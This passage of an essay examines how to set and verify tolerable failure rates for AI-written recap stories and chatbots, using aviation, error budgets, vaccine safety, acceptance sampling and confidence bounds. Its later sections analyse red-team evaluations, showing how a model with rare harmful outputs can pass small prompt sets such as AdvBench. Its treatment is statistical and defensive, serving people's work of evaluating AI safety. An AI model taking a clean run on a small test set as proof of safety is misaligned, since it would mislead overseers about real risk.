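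Withholding one recap story usually harms the user much less than refusing to answer their question. They didn't ask for the story, may never know it existed, and can receive a fallback with the same statistics. The total loss still grows with the number of stories withheld. A producer can therefore withhold a story on weaker suspicion than would justify refusing to answer a question about someone's health. An omission can still occasionally hurt, as the gap in one bereaved user's Facebook review did.

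### Which failures a reply can repair

The allowance for chat should depend on the kind of failure, because *c* varies so much. It is probably highest for misunderstandings and wrong tone. A user who wanted a plain answer and got a jokey one can see the problem immediately and ask for another version. Some users prevent the problem by saying what they want in advance. Anthropic found that users told Claude how to interact with them in 30% of conversations. For harmless failures of this kind, mostly in Class 4 of the severity rubric, the tolerable rate for a chatbot could reasonably be several times the rate for a recap.

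The allowance for user correction should be much smaller for plausible falsehoods. Unless the user knows the answer or can check it, *c* may be close to zero. A wrong statistic is then about as likely to go uncorrected in a chat as in a recap, and the person may rely on it more in a chat if they asked for it to help them make a decision.

Other failures do their harm as soon as someone reads them. If Fable's app had let Trammell reply, it could have apologised and written a better summary, but she would already have read the insult. Robins could question Meta's AI further, but that only exposed more. In a slow escalation, the user may not want to correct the model. The chance to reply is therefore a poor reason to tolerate a higher rate of critical and serious failures (Classes 1 and 2) in chat.

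## Setting a tolerable failure rate

Since the recipients of a recap can correct so little, the producer has to decide before release how many failures it will accept. A percentage is a poor place to start. Few people have any feeling for whether 0.001% is strict, but most can say whether they would be comfortable with 14,000 users getting an insult, which is what 0.001% of the Archive's 1.4 billion outputs comes to. It is easier to begin with people and work back to a rate:

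1. Choose a severity class.
2. State the largest number of people that failures in this class may affect.
3. Divide that number by the number of outputs in the batch. The result is the tolerable rate.
4. Test the batch, and release it only if the upper bound on its failure rate is below the tolerable rate.

If a producer will accept critical failures affecting at most ten people, the tolerable rate for a batch the size of the Archive is 10 ÷ 1.4 billion, or about seven in a billion. The caps in this table are illustrative, and another producer could defend different ones.

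| Severity class | Illustrative cap on people affected | Tolerable rate | One failure per | Share of 350 million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Critical | 10 | 7 in a billion | 140 million outputs | 1 in 35 million |
| 2. Serious | 1,000 | 7 in 10 million | 1.4 million outputs | 1 in 350,000 |
| 3. Moderate | 100,000 | 7 in 100,000 | 14,000 outputs | 1 in 3,500 |
| 4. Minor | 10 million | 7 in 1,000 | 140 outputs | 1 in 35 |

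Dividing the cap on people affected by the number of outputs assumes that each failure affects a different person. If some people receive several failures, fewer people are affected than the cap allows, so the rate is stricter than necessary. The rate is too lenient when a failure affects people besides the recipient, such as when a summary makes a false claim about a celebrity or a user posts a screenshot of it.

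A cap on the number of people affected also becomes too loose as the batch shrinks. A reading app that sends 10,000 summaries and uses the same cap of ten would allow a critical failure rate of 0.1%, and each summary would carry 140,000 times the risk of a story in the larger batch. A small producer therefore needs both a cap and a maximum rate, and should apply whichever is stricter.

### Whose failure rate, and how sure

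The last step uses the upper bound because a test can come out well by luck. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a customer support chatbot that answers questions about billing disputes but cannot change accounts. The company will accept it only if the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious failures, such as giving materially wrong advice or disclosing private account details, is below 2.5% of conversations. In the test, the estimated rate is 1.8% and the upper bound is 2.9%. The company should not accept the chatbot, even though the estimate is under the limit and the true rate may be too.

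Zhao argues more broadly that a failure rate is specific to particular users. Two people can see very different failure rates from the same program because they give it different inputs. In one evaluation that Zhao cites, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions were like the first set and 10% like the second, about 87% of the answers would be right. With the proportions reversed, about 59% would be right. Zhao therefore proposes that any claim of reliability should state the users, the unit being counted, the severity of the failures, the version of the system and the changes that would require a new test.

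The proposal is a research agenda that nobody has yet tested as a whole. One of its hardest parts is estimating what users will ask, but that part is much easier for a recap because the producer already has every input. The producer could claim, for example, that serious failures are below the limit for Brazilian listeners with short histories when a specific model and prompt generate the recaps. If engineers changed the prompt to fix a fault, they would need to test the new outputs before repeating the claim.

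For critical failures, no practical sample is large enough to bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to seven in a billion. Even if all 165,000 stories that Spotify sampled had been sound, the true rate could still have been as high as about one in 55,000. A producer that sets a limit this strict has to support it with evidence other than sampling, as aircraft manufacturers do.

### Aviation's severity categories

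Aircraft designers have to show that the worst failures are so rare that nobody expects one during the whole working life of every aircraft of the type. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, sets an allowed probability for each category of severity in its guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). A minor failure, which might cause some physical discomfort, may occur about once in 1,000 flight hours. A major one, which might injure passengers, may occur once in 100,000 hours, and a hazardous one, which might kill a small number of people, once in 10 million. A catastrophic failure, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, may occur no more than about once in a billion hours.

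Each category is a hundred times stricter than the one before, and the illustrative caps for the Archive follow the same pattern. The two scales are otherwise not comparable, because one is measured per flight hour and the other per story, and a bad story doesn't cause the kind of harm a plane crash does.

The limit of one per billion flight hours for each catastrophic system failure came from rough arithmetic for Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the rate equally among them, giving each a limit of one per billion hours. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable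 record in service.

A recap's producer can divide its cap in the same way. If engineers identify five routes to a critical failure, such as leaking an address or a child's name, a cap of ten failures allows two per route. To divide the cap, someone has to list the routes, and any route they miss gets no allowance.

However, the FAA does not let a manufacturer rely on a calculated probability alone. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, and several failures with a common cause count as one. A calculated probability of one in a billion is also not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. One model writes every story in a recap, so a producer following the single-failure rule could not rely on the model alone to prevent critical failures. It would need an independent check or have to keep the dangerous data out of the prompt. After Fable,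 it would also be hard to argue from a calculation alone that a "roast" will never target someone's race.

The FAA sets no limit on how often systems that exist for passengers' convenience, such as in-flight entertainment, may fail. But it expects manufacturers to design these systems so that their failures do not affect safety, and to check that a faulty screen cannot start a fire or interfere with the equipment that flies the aircraft. Applying this approach to a recap would mean tolerating many dull stories but designing the feature so that it cannot produce critical failures.

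### Error budgets

Site reliability engineering, the discipline Google developed for keeping online services running, assumes that some failure is normal. Google's *Embracing Risk* argues that perfect reliability costs too much, because one improvement may cost 100 times as much as the last, and that users often would not notice it. A person whose phone works 99% of the time cannot tell whether the service behind it works 99.99% or 99.999% of the time.

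Each service therefore has a target, and the difference between that target and 100% is its error budget. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes an imaginary online game with a target of 99.9%. If the game receives a million requests in four weeks, it may fail 1,000 of them. If it fails more, the team halts all releases except urgent fixes until the service is back within its target. If a single incident uses over 20% of the four-week budget, the team must write up an investigation and make at least one top-priority repair.

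One purpose of the budget is to settle arguments between developers, who want to release new features, and reliability engineers, who want to avoid breakdowns. Without an agreed number, the outcome may depend on who negotiates better. The number works only if someone has the authority to stop a launch. With both in place, the Washington Post's product team would have found it harder to recommend releasing AI podcasts after at least two-thirds of the test scripts had failed.

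Google applies the same method to batch jobs by counting the records processed successfully. But a service that exceeds its error budget can improve over the following weeks, whereas a recap may use up its whole year's budget in a day. Also, when a request fails, the user usually sees an error and tries again, but generating a new recap does not undo an insult in the first one.

Money is also a poor guide to how much serious harm to tolerate. In Google's worked example, a service with $1 million in revenue would earn another $900 by raising its share of successful requests from 99.9% to 99.99%, so the improvement is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. This reasoning works for advertisements that fail to load, but an insulting summary may cost the company almost nothing because the reader bears the harm.

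Google also distinguishes errors by severity. It compares a contacts app that fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. Engineers would fix the pictures quickly while the app kept running, but the leak would justify shutting the service down. An error budget suits minor and moderate failures, but a single confirmed critical failure should stop the release, even if the cap for that class is ten.

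### Published prevalence on social platforms

Social media companies have a closer equivalent to a recap's failure rate, called prevalence, and some of them publish it. Prevalence is the share of views that go to content that breaks the platform's rules. A company estimates it by sampling views and having people or models label the content. Facebook (2019) compares this to testing the air for a pollutant. A post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post seen once. Prevalence also includes harmful content that nobody reported, which a count of complaints would miss.

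Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts violent and graphic content at 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.15–0.16% at the end of 2025. Meta attributes the rise to world events. Over the same period, adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%, after Meta began using language models to close gaps in enforcement.

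These figures measure what got through, not what Meta would consider acceptable. 0.2% is also a poor benchmark for a recap's producer, because Facebook's users upload the violent images themselves, while the producer writes every word it sends.

Pinterest measures the prevalence of policy-violating content every day. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe its system, which gives a 95% confidence interval with each estimate and can break one sample down by country, content age or where in the app people saw the content. They found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed user reports, which is another reason to distrust a failure count based on complaints. Pinterest keeps its absolute levels for sensitive policies confidential, so outsiders can't judge how well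 it does on them.

Counting views would change the figures for a recap. According to Morning Brew (2025), Wrapped engaged 245 million users in 2024, well below the 350 million eligible for the Archive a year later, so many stories may have gone unread. A story that someone shares may have thousands of readers. Nobody knows before release which stories people will open or share, so the cautious assumption is that they will open them all.

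Measured prevalence can also change when only the method of measurement has changed. In late 2025 several of Meta's figures rose, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* attributes this largely to changes in how it trains reviewers and checks their work. Google's *Transparency Report* explains that YouTube's version, the Violative View Rate, will rise whenever the company bans a new type of content. A tolerable rate means little unless the producer fixes the written rules and the graders' instructions before the test, since a batch could otherwise pass because someone relaxed a definition.

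### Rotavirus vaccines

RotaShield was the first vaccine licensed in the United States against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. About 7,000 infants had received it in studies before it was licensed, according to the CDC, the US public health agency. It was on the market for nine months. CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* recounts that the agency advised doctors to stop using it on 16 July 1999, after reports that 15 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another and causes an obstruction.

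Two large investigations followed. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* estimates that the vaccine caused one or two extra cases for every 10,000 infants vaccinated. That October the agency's advisory committee withdrew its recommendation, and the manufacturer took the vaccine off the market.

The earlier studies could easily have missed this risk. Among 7,000 infants, a risk of one or two in 10,000 produces 0.7 to 1.4 extra cases on average, and the chance of seeing none is between 25% and 50%. Even one case would have been weak evidence, because some infants develop the condition without any vaccine.

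The trial of a later vaccine, RotaTeq, was ten times as large. It involved 71,725 infants and found no statistically significant risk of intussusception within 42 days (Damlo, 2007, *CDC Reports on Postmarketing Safety of the Rotateq Vaccine*). If half of those infants received the vaccine, a risk like RotaShield's would have caused about four to seven extra cases, enough to give researchers a reasonable chance of noticing it.

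The trial did not detect a smaller risk. After RotaTeq was in general use, researchers linked it to about 15 extra cases per million vaccinated infants, according to Live Science's *Rotavirus Vaccine Linked to Serious Intestinal Disorder in Infants*. On the same assumption, the trial would have included about half an extra case. RotaTeq and another newer vaccine, Rotarix, both stayed in use, although NEJM Journal Watch gives a range of one to six extra cases per 100,000 for them across several countries.

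So a risk of 10 to 20 in 100,000 led to withdrawal, but a risk of 1 to 6 in 100,000 did not. According to *Rotavirus Vaccine*, a public information page, rotavirus caused 55,000 to 70,000 hospitalisations and dozens of deaths a year in the United States before vaccination, and 453,000 infant deaths a year worldwide. Giving RotaShield to all of the about four million babies born in the United States each year would have caused some 400 to 800 bowel obstructions. The authorities withdrew it even though it might well have prevented many more hospital stays than that.

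Reporting the wrong number of new artists is trivial compared with causing a bowel obstruction, so the vaccine rates cannot be copied into the table. But they suggest that people accept very little serious harm from a product given to healthy people, even when it saves lives, and a recap is far less beneficial than a vaccine.

### Whether any number of harmed people is acceptable

Writing "1,000 people" beside a class of failures that includes racist insults looks callous, but the main reason to do it is that the alternatives are worse. Spotify's engineers concluded that at the scale of a billion stories "failures are inevitable". Ben Treynor Sloss, who founded site reliability engineering at Google, held that 100% is the wrong target for almost everything, according to a talk published in Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*. A company that promises zero failures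 and releases the product anyway still tolerates some rate of failure. Because it has never written that rate down, nobody can challenge the rate or notice when the company exceeds it.

A critic can accept all of that for aircraft and vaccines and still object to it for a recap. Passengers get where they are going, and the infants exposed to a vaccine's risk are also the ones it protects. A listener insulted about their race never asked for the story, which could have given them a minute's amusement at most. Much of the benefit goes to the company. Morning Brew quotes Spotify's co-president, Alex Norström, calling Wrapped "a significant driver of our business". The critic sees no good reason to go ahead if the producer can predict that a few people will be hurt and could send everyone plain statistics instead.

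Defenders of failure budgets can answer that plain statistics hurt people too. Facebook's Year in Review contained no generated text when it showed Eric Meyer his daughter's picture, and a list of top songs can remind someone of a funeral. A rule against all predictable harm would rule out every recap, along with birthday reminders. This is a good answer to anyone who demands zero failures, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the generated story should be compared with the fallback the same person would otherwise have seen. A table of listening minutes can remind someone of a bad day, but it can't call them a "diversity devotee". The extra harm from generated text has to be weighed against the extra enjoyment, and there is little evidence of how large that enjoyment is.

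The critic also complains that an average conceals who gets hurt. A campaigner quoted by TechCentral made this point about Facebook's statistics on self-harm images, saying they were likely to "underplay the lived experience of a vulnerable young person" when an algorithm keeps showing that person such images. The same could happen under the caps in the table. Suppose that all 1,000 serious failures fall on 0.5% of listeners, who receive 7 million of the outputs. The batch would still meet its limit of seven in 10 million, but the failure rate within that group would be one in 7,000, or 200 times the limit.

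A producer can partly solve this by applying the tolerable rate to each group as well as to the whole batch. The group would then be allowed five serious failures instead of 1,000. If a group is small, with only 4,000 outputs for example, the producer can check every one. The method fails for groups that the producer cannot identify, such as the recently bereaved.

The two sides disagree more about critical and serious failures than about the rest. For wrong counts and flat jokes, I think the case for budgets is plainly stronger, since the harm is slight and eliminating every error would take more effort than it is worth. For summaries that insult people or expose children, the critic is right that a producer should first remove whatever makes the failure possible, even if the summaries become less fun. It can drop the roast, or keep family details out of the prompt. Some risk will remain,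 and the producer still needs a tolerable failure rate to decide whether that risk is small enough. Setting a rate doesn't justify leaving a known failure in place. Doctors stopped using RotaShield within days of the warning, even though its risk was also small.

### Comparing a chat rate with a batch rate

Chatbot failures are usually counted per reply, while the recipient of a recap cares about the chance of getting a bad story this year. To compare the two, convert both into the chance that one person meets at least one failure over the same period. If failures are independent, with a rate *p* and *n* outputs per person, that chance is

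1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At an assumed failure rate of 0.1%, someone who receives four recap stories has a 0.4% chance of seeing at least one failure. Someone who receives 1,000 chatbot replies in a year, about three a day, has a 63% chance. To bring that person's risk down to 0.4%, the chatbot would need a failure rate of about four in a million, which is 250 times lower. If users corrected half of the chatbot's failures, a rate of eight in a million would leave the same number uncorrected.

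This reverses the usual expectation that a chatbot can be laxer, but the result depends on counting failures per person. The chatbot's user also got help from 1,000 replies. If failures are counted per output, both products start with the same tolerable rate, and the chatbot's can then be raised to allow for the errors its users correct. Aviation counts per flight hour, so frequent flyers bear more risk in exchange for more travel. Neither basis is wrong, but a company can make its record look better by choosing the more favorable one. Meta reported the same mistaken removals in the third quarter of 2025 in two ways, as about one in ten of its removals and as fewer than one in 1,000 of all items posted.

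The conversion becomes unreliable when failures are not independent. One misunderstanding early in a chat can spoil the next five replies, so the whole conversation is a better unit than the reply. Some users also ask about riskier subjects than others, so the 63% would be too high for most people and too low for a few. The risk per reply can also change during the year, because a chatbot company can learn from failures and change the system.

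The formula also cannot convert one kind of harm into another. It can compare wrong statistics in a chat with wrong statistics in a recap, provided both products use the same rules. But to combine the two products into a single rate, someone would have to judge how many insulting summaries are equivalent to one conversation that deepens a delusion over several weeks, and the combined rate would hide that judgement.

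## How many outputs to check before release

To check whether a batch meets its tolerable rate, a producer grades a random sample of outputs and calculates the upper bound on the failure rate. We first assume that the grader never makes a mistake.

### The rule of three

If a share *p* of the outputs are failures, a random output is acceptable with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* random outputs are all acceptable with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When a producer checks *n* outputs and finds no failures, the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

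(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

If a producer checks n outputs and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean outputs, the upper bound is about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean outputs, and lowering it to 0.01% takes 30,000.

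If the check does turn up failures, the producer needs a more general formula, the Clopper-Pearson bound. For *k* failures among *n* outputs, the bound is the value of *p* at which finding *k* or fewer would have had a 5% chance:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*.

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* outputs from *n*. When *k* is zero, only the first term, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, remains. A computer can solve the equation for *p* at any value of *k*. For rare failures, the bound is close to 4.7 ÷ *n* after one failure, 6.3 ÷ *n* after two and 10.5 ÷ *n* after five. One failure among 300 outputs therefore raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

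Publishing such a bound requires no extra testing, since anyone who has run a test already knows *n* and *k*. Few AI companies publish even those two numbers. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) reviewed nine public safety disclosures and found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials.

### How often a faulty system passes

Red-team tests use prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. A model that sometimes gives harmful answers can still pass such a test without giving one, which Kaur calls false certification. Kaur calculated how often this would happen for a model with a known rate of harmful answers. The first four rows of the table are Kaur's results. The last row applies the same formula, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, to a sample the size of Spotify's.

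| Outputs tested | True rate 1% | True rate 0.1% | True rate 0.01% | True rate 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% | 99.5% |
| 2,100 | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% | 97.9% |
| 5,000 | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 60.7% | 95.1% |
| 165,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 19.2% |

AdvBench, one of the most widely cited sets of red-team prompts, has 520 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand times would, more often than not, get through all 520 without giving one. Testers would need about 3,000 prompts to reduce the chance of such a model passing to below 5%, and the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100.

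Kaur does not dismiss small tests. A clean run on 520 prompts is strong evidence against a 1% failure rate, because a model that bad would almost certainly have failed at least once. The same run does little to distinguish a 0.1% rate from a 0.05% rate, since a model would pass 59% of the time at the first rate and 77% at the second.

It takes even more outputs to show that one version of a system is better than another. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a team needs about 3,700 outputs from each version, according to Kaur. By the same calculation, detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% takes about 37,000 from each. If Spotify's engineers compared prompt versions on a few hundred stories at a time, they could judge the tone but were unlikely to detect whether a change had halved the rate of a rare failure.

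### What 165,000 checks can show

The one-in-55,000 bound given earlier for a check of 165,000 stories that found no failures comes from the rule of three (3 ÷ 165,000). At that rate, a batch of 1.4 billion could contain up to about 25,000 failures.

A sample of this size gives a much more precise estimate for a more common failure. If the rate were 0.1%, the sample would contain about 165 failures. The 95% range around that count is 141 to 192, so the producer would know the rate to within roughly 15% and could estimate that the batch contains between 1.2 and 1.6 million failures.

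Under the illustrative caps for the four severity classes, the batch would pass with up to about 1,120 minor failures in the sample. It could have up to five moderate failures, which would put the upper bound on their rate at 6.4 in 100,000. The limit is about 7.1, and a sixth failure would push the bound just over it. The sample is too small for the batch to pass on serious or critical failures, even if the graders find none.

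The producer has to choose the sample size before seeing any results. Otherwise, it could keep checking until a lucky run of good outputs pushed the bound below the limit, and then stop. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) points out that stopping when the result first looks satisfactory makes the true error rate higher than the stated one. The paper's method uses wider bounds that stay valid whenever the tester stops. Factories have long solved the problem more simply, by writing the stopping rule in advance.

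### Treating the batch as a factory lot

Manufacturers have the same problem with bolts and light bulbs. In acceptance sampling, an inspector checks a random sample from a lot, such as a day's production, and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the result. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* explains that the US military first used the method on bullets in the Second World War. The military couldn't test every bullet because testing used them up, but skipping the tests would have risked malfunctions in battle.

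Two Bell System engineers developed the method. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) contains the basic idea, and *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) gives the number of pieces to check and the number of defects to allow. To use the tables, an inspector first sets a lot tolerance, which is equivalent to a tolerable rate, and a consumer's risk, which is the chance of accepting a lot with exactly that defect rate. Dodge and Romig set this risk at 10%, while a 95% upper bound corresponds to 5%. If the sample contains more defects than allowed, the factory inspects every remaining piece and replaces the bad ones.

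One of their examples is a lot of 1,000 pieces with a tolerance of 3%, from a factory whose usual defect rate is 0.45%. The smallest possible sample is 75 pieces with no defects allowed. But a typical lot would fail that test 29% of the time, and the factory would then have to inspect the other 925 pieces, which brings the average to 340 inspections per lot. A sample of 170 with two defects allowed protects the customer equally well, but only 4% of typical lots fail and the average falls to 205.

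A recap producer faces the same choice. For moderate failures, a batch would satisfy the illustrative limit if a check of 42,000 outputs found no failures, or if a check of 165,000 found at most five. If the true rate were 2 in 100,000, well within the limit, the batch would fail the smaller check 57% of the time and the larger one 12% of the time. A team that checks fewer outputs may therefore have to delay a release that is good enough.

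Double sampling can reduce the number of checks. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, gives an example for another lot of 1,000. The inspector checks 88 items, accepts the lot if at most one is defective, and rejects it if four or more are. If two or three are defective, the inspector checks 88 more and accepts the lot if the total number of defects is at most four. This plan gives almost the same protection as a single sample of 134 with three defects allowed, and it requires fewer checks on average. Looking at the results early is legitimate here because the inspector wrote the rule first.

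The rule of three treats a batch as though it were endless. A recap batch is finite, and once someone has checked an output, that output is no longer in doubt. If a batch of *N* outputs contains *D* failures, the chance that a random sample of *n* misses all of them is

C(*N* − *D*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*) ≈ (1 − *n*/*N*)ᴰ.

Each failure has a chance of *n*/*N* of being in the sample, so the chance that all *D* failures are missed is about (1 − *n*/*N*)ᴰ. To be 95% confident that the Archive contained fewer than ten critical failures, a producer would need to check 26% of the batch, or 362 million stories, and find none. That is the share *f* for which (1 − *f*)¹⁰ = 0.05.

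| Failures to rule out in 1.4 billion | Clean outputs needed | Share of the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1.33 billion | 95% |
| 10 or more | 362 million | 26% |
| 100 or more | 41 million | 3% |
| 1,000 or more | 4.2 million | 0.3% |
| 100,000 or more | 42,000 | 0.003% |
| 10 million or more | 418 | 0.00003% |

To rule out ten or more failures, the rule of three would require about 420 million checks, some 57 million more than a calculation that treats the batch as finite. For the smaller samples in the table, the difference is negligible. Schilling designed a zero-failure plan for finite lots on the same principle, but with 90% confidence instead of 95%. At that level, ruling out ten or more failures would require checking about 21% of the batch and finding no failures, which is still far too many outputs for people to read.

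Dodge and Romig warned that sampling may not suit a vital characteristic if the factory can feasibly inspect every piece, so they would probably not have relied on sampling here. Inspecting every story is feasible because software can read all 1.4 billion and, unlike testing a bullet, checking a story doesn't destroy it.

Dodge and Romig also published tables that limit the average share of defects a customer receives over many lots. These tables suit a factory that ships every day, but they are less useful for a product that ships once a year, because a low average in earlier years does not help a listener who gets an insult in December.

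### Checking small groups

A group with 0.1% of the Archive's outputs, perhaps the listeners in one small country, has 1.4 million stories, but a random sample of 165,000 would include only about 165 of them. If all 165 were sound, the upper bound on the group's failure rate would be 1.8%, a thousand times the bound for the whole batch. Even with a clean sample, there could be up to 25,000 failures in the batch, and all of them could be in the stories sent to this group of about 350,000 people.

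When quality varies from one part of a lot to another, Dodge and Romig recommend drawing from each part in proportion to its size. This guarantees the group its 165 stories but no more. They also advise against combining pieces made under different conditions in one lot. For a recap, this is a reason to test each language, story type and prompt version separately, since the producer knows all three for every output.

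To learn about the small group, the producer has to oversample it, which means checking more of its outputs than its size would justify. Suppose the graders check 20,000 stories from the group and 145,000 from everyone else. They find 40 failures in the group, a rate of 0.2%, and 29 among the rest, a rate of 0.02%. Dividing all 69 failures by 165,000 gives 0.042%, which is far too high for the batch, because the group makes up 12% of the sample but only 0.1% of the outputs. The producer has to weight each rate by the group's true share:

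0.001 × 0.2% + 0.999 × 0.02% = 0.0202%.

The batch's failure rate is about half what the raw count suggests, and the producer also learns that one group's rate is ten times everyone else's. A plain random sample would have contained a third of one failure from that group on average, and none 72% of the time. Checking 145,000 outputs from the other listeners instead of 165,000 loses only a little precision. With no failures among them, the upper bound on their failure rate would have been 2.1 in 100,000 instead of 1.8.

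The Clopper-Pearson formula does not apply directly to a weighted total. A simple, cautious alternative is to calculate a 97.5% upper bound for each of the two groups, then combine the bounds using the same weights. The chance that at least one of the bounds is too low is at most 5%, so the combined bound holds with at least 95% confidence.

Testing more groups makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. At 95% confidence, a group whose failure rate is just over the limit passes one time in 20, so if 100 groups were all slightly over, about five would pass. To keep the chance of even one such mistake below 5%, the producer would have to test each group at 99.95% confidence, which takes about 7.6 ÷ *p* clean outputs per group instead of 3 ÷ *p*. Testing only a few groups where failures seem likely, such as readers of books about disability after the failures at Fable, takes fewer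 outputs. The producer can also oversample individual outputs that look risky, a technique called importance sampling.

### Outputs that fail together

The bounds above hold even if a single bug causes every failure, as long as the producer draws outputs one at a time, at random, from the finished batch. Each draw then has the same chance of finding a failure whether or not the failures are related. The bounds may not hold if the producer draws outputs in clusters.

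Suppose the graders pick 41,250 listeners and read all four stories for each. That is also 165,000 stories, but if one bad story meant that the other three were bad as well, the last three would add no information. The upper bound after a clean check would be 3 ÷ 41,250, or 7.3 in 100,000, four times as high as before. In less extreme cases, statisticians divide the sample size by the design effect,

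1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of outputs in each cluster and *ρ* measures how strongly they tend to fail together, from 0 for unrelated outputs to 1 for outputs that always share the same fate. With four stories per listener and a *ρ* of 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, and 165,000 stories are worth about 66,000. If Spotify drew its random sample story by story, only about 30 pairs among the 165,000 would have belonged to the same listener, so this effect would have been negligible.

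A shared bug can shrink the effective sample much more if the clusters are large. If a producer saves effort by grading 1,650 blocks of 100 consecutive outputs, each block from one server, and server faults give the outputs in a block a *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 10.9. The sample is then worth only about 15,000 independent outputs, and after a clean result the batch could still contain up to about 280,000 failures, rather than 25,000. Kaur warns that putting this reduced size into the usual formula gives only a rough answer, and recommends a statistical model that includes the dependence directly. No correction can help if the sample leaves out the affected part of the batch. A team that grades only the first hour of a four-day run will miss failures caused by a corrupt data file that the system loads on the third day.

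Outputs generated from the same input also form clusters. Anthropic tested its Claude 2 model on 328 harmful prompts, sampling five responses to each, and reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% range of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts, but the share of bad responses among the 1,640 can't be calculated because Anthropic counted prompts rather than responses. Similarly, a recap producer that generates five test stories from each of 33,000 listeners' data should not describe them as 165,000 independent tests.

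### Why a clean test proves less for a chatbot

Statisticians distinguish between sampling from one finite lot, which SAS's *Types of Sampling Plans* calls Type A, and sampling from a process that keeps producing, which it calls Type B. A finished batch of recaps is a clear example of Type A. A chatbot is closer to Type B, since the company wants to know about replies that don't exist yet. The usual Type B formulas assume a constant failure rate, as a well-run machine might have.

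A chatbot's failure rate changes as users bring up new subjects after an election or an earthquake and attackers look for prompts that the testers missed. Kaur points out that finding no failures on one collection of prompts sets no upper bound on the failure rate for a different collection unless something links the two. In the extreme case, only one kind of request causes harm, and it makes up almost all of what real users send but none of the test.

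Kaur also found that the prompts in AdvBench and another test set, HarmBench, resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real queries to chatbots. That comparison covers only ordinary use. The test prompts may be quite close to what attackers write, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

A recap producer can bound the failure rate of its release by sampling the outputs it will deliver. A chatbot company can sample its users' conversations after release, which gives a sound bound on last week's failure rate but only a reasonable guess about next week's. A recap producer that relies on a pilot run on last year's listening data has much the same problem, because it must guess how often this year's outputs will fail.

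### The limits of testing

Safety engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and a single failure would give only a poor estimate of the failure rate.

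*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. It finds that someone who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for some time without failing should give it an even chance of running for as long again without failing. By the same formula, someone who has seen 165,000 sound stories and knows nothing else should put the chance that the rest of the 1.4 billion are all sound at about one in 8,500.

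Stronger confidence has to come from other knowledge, such as a good record with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after *n* successes in *n* attempts, with no other information, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Ten flawless recaps would therefore justify about 92% confidence that the eleventh will be flawless too. Even that assumes all eleven are the same kind of product, which is doubtful if the producer has changed the model or rewritten the prompt.

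Testers can also combine sampling with proof. Ray and Thakkar's tool, DiSE, uses logic to prove that a program behaves correctly on some regions of its inputs, then samples only from the rest. Certifying a failure rate below one in a billion by sampling alone takes three billion runs without a failure. If proof covers all but 0.1% of the inputs that the program will receive in use, three million are enough. This assumes that the tester knows exactly how often each input occurs, which is rare for most software but realistic for a recap.

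DiSE handles ordinary programs with whole-number inputs, so it can't prove anything about a language model. In a recap, it could at most verify code such as the rules that pick a listener's remarkable days. The arithmetic still suggests a way to reduce checking. Suppose a producer sends model-written stories to only 1% of listeners and fully verified fixed text to everyone else. Ruling out ten or more critical failures among the 14 million model-written stories would still require checking 26% of them and finding none, but that is 3.6 million stories instead of 362 million.

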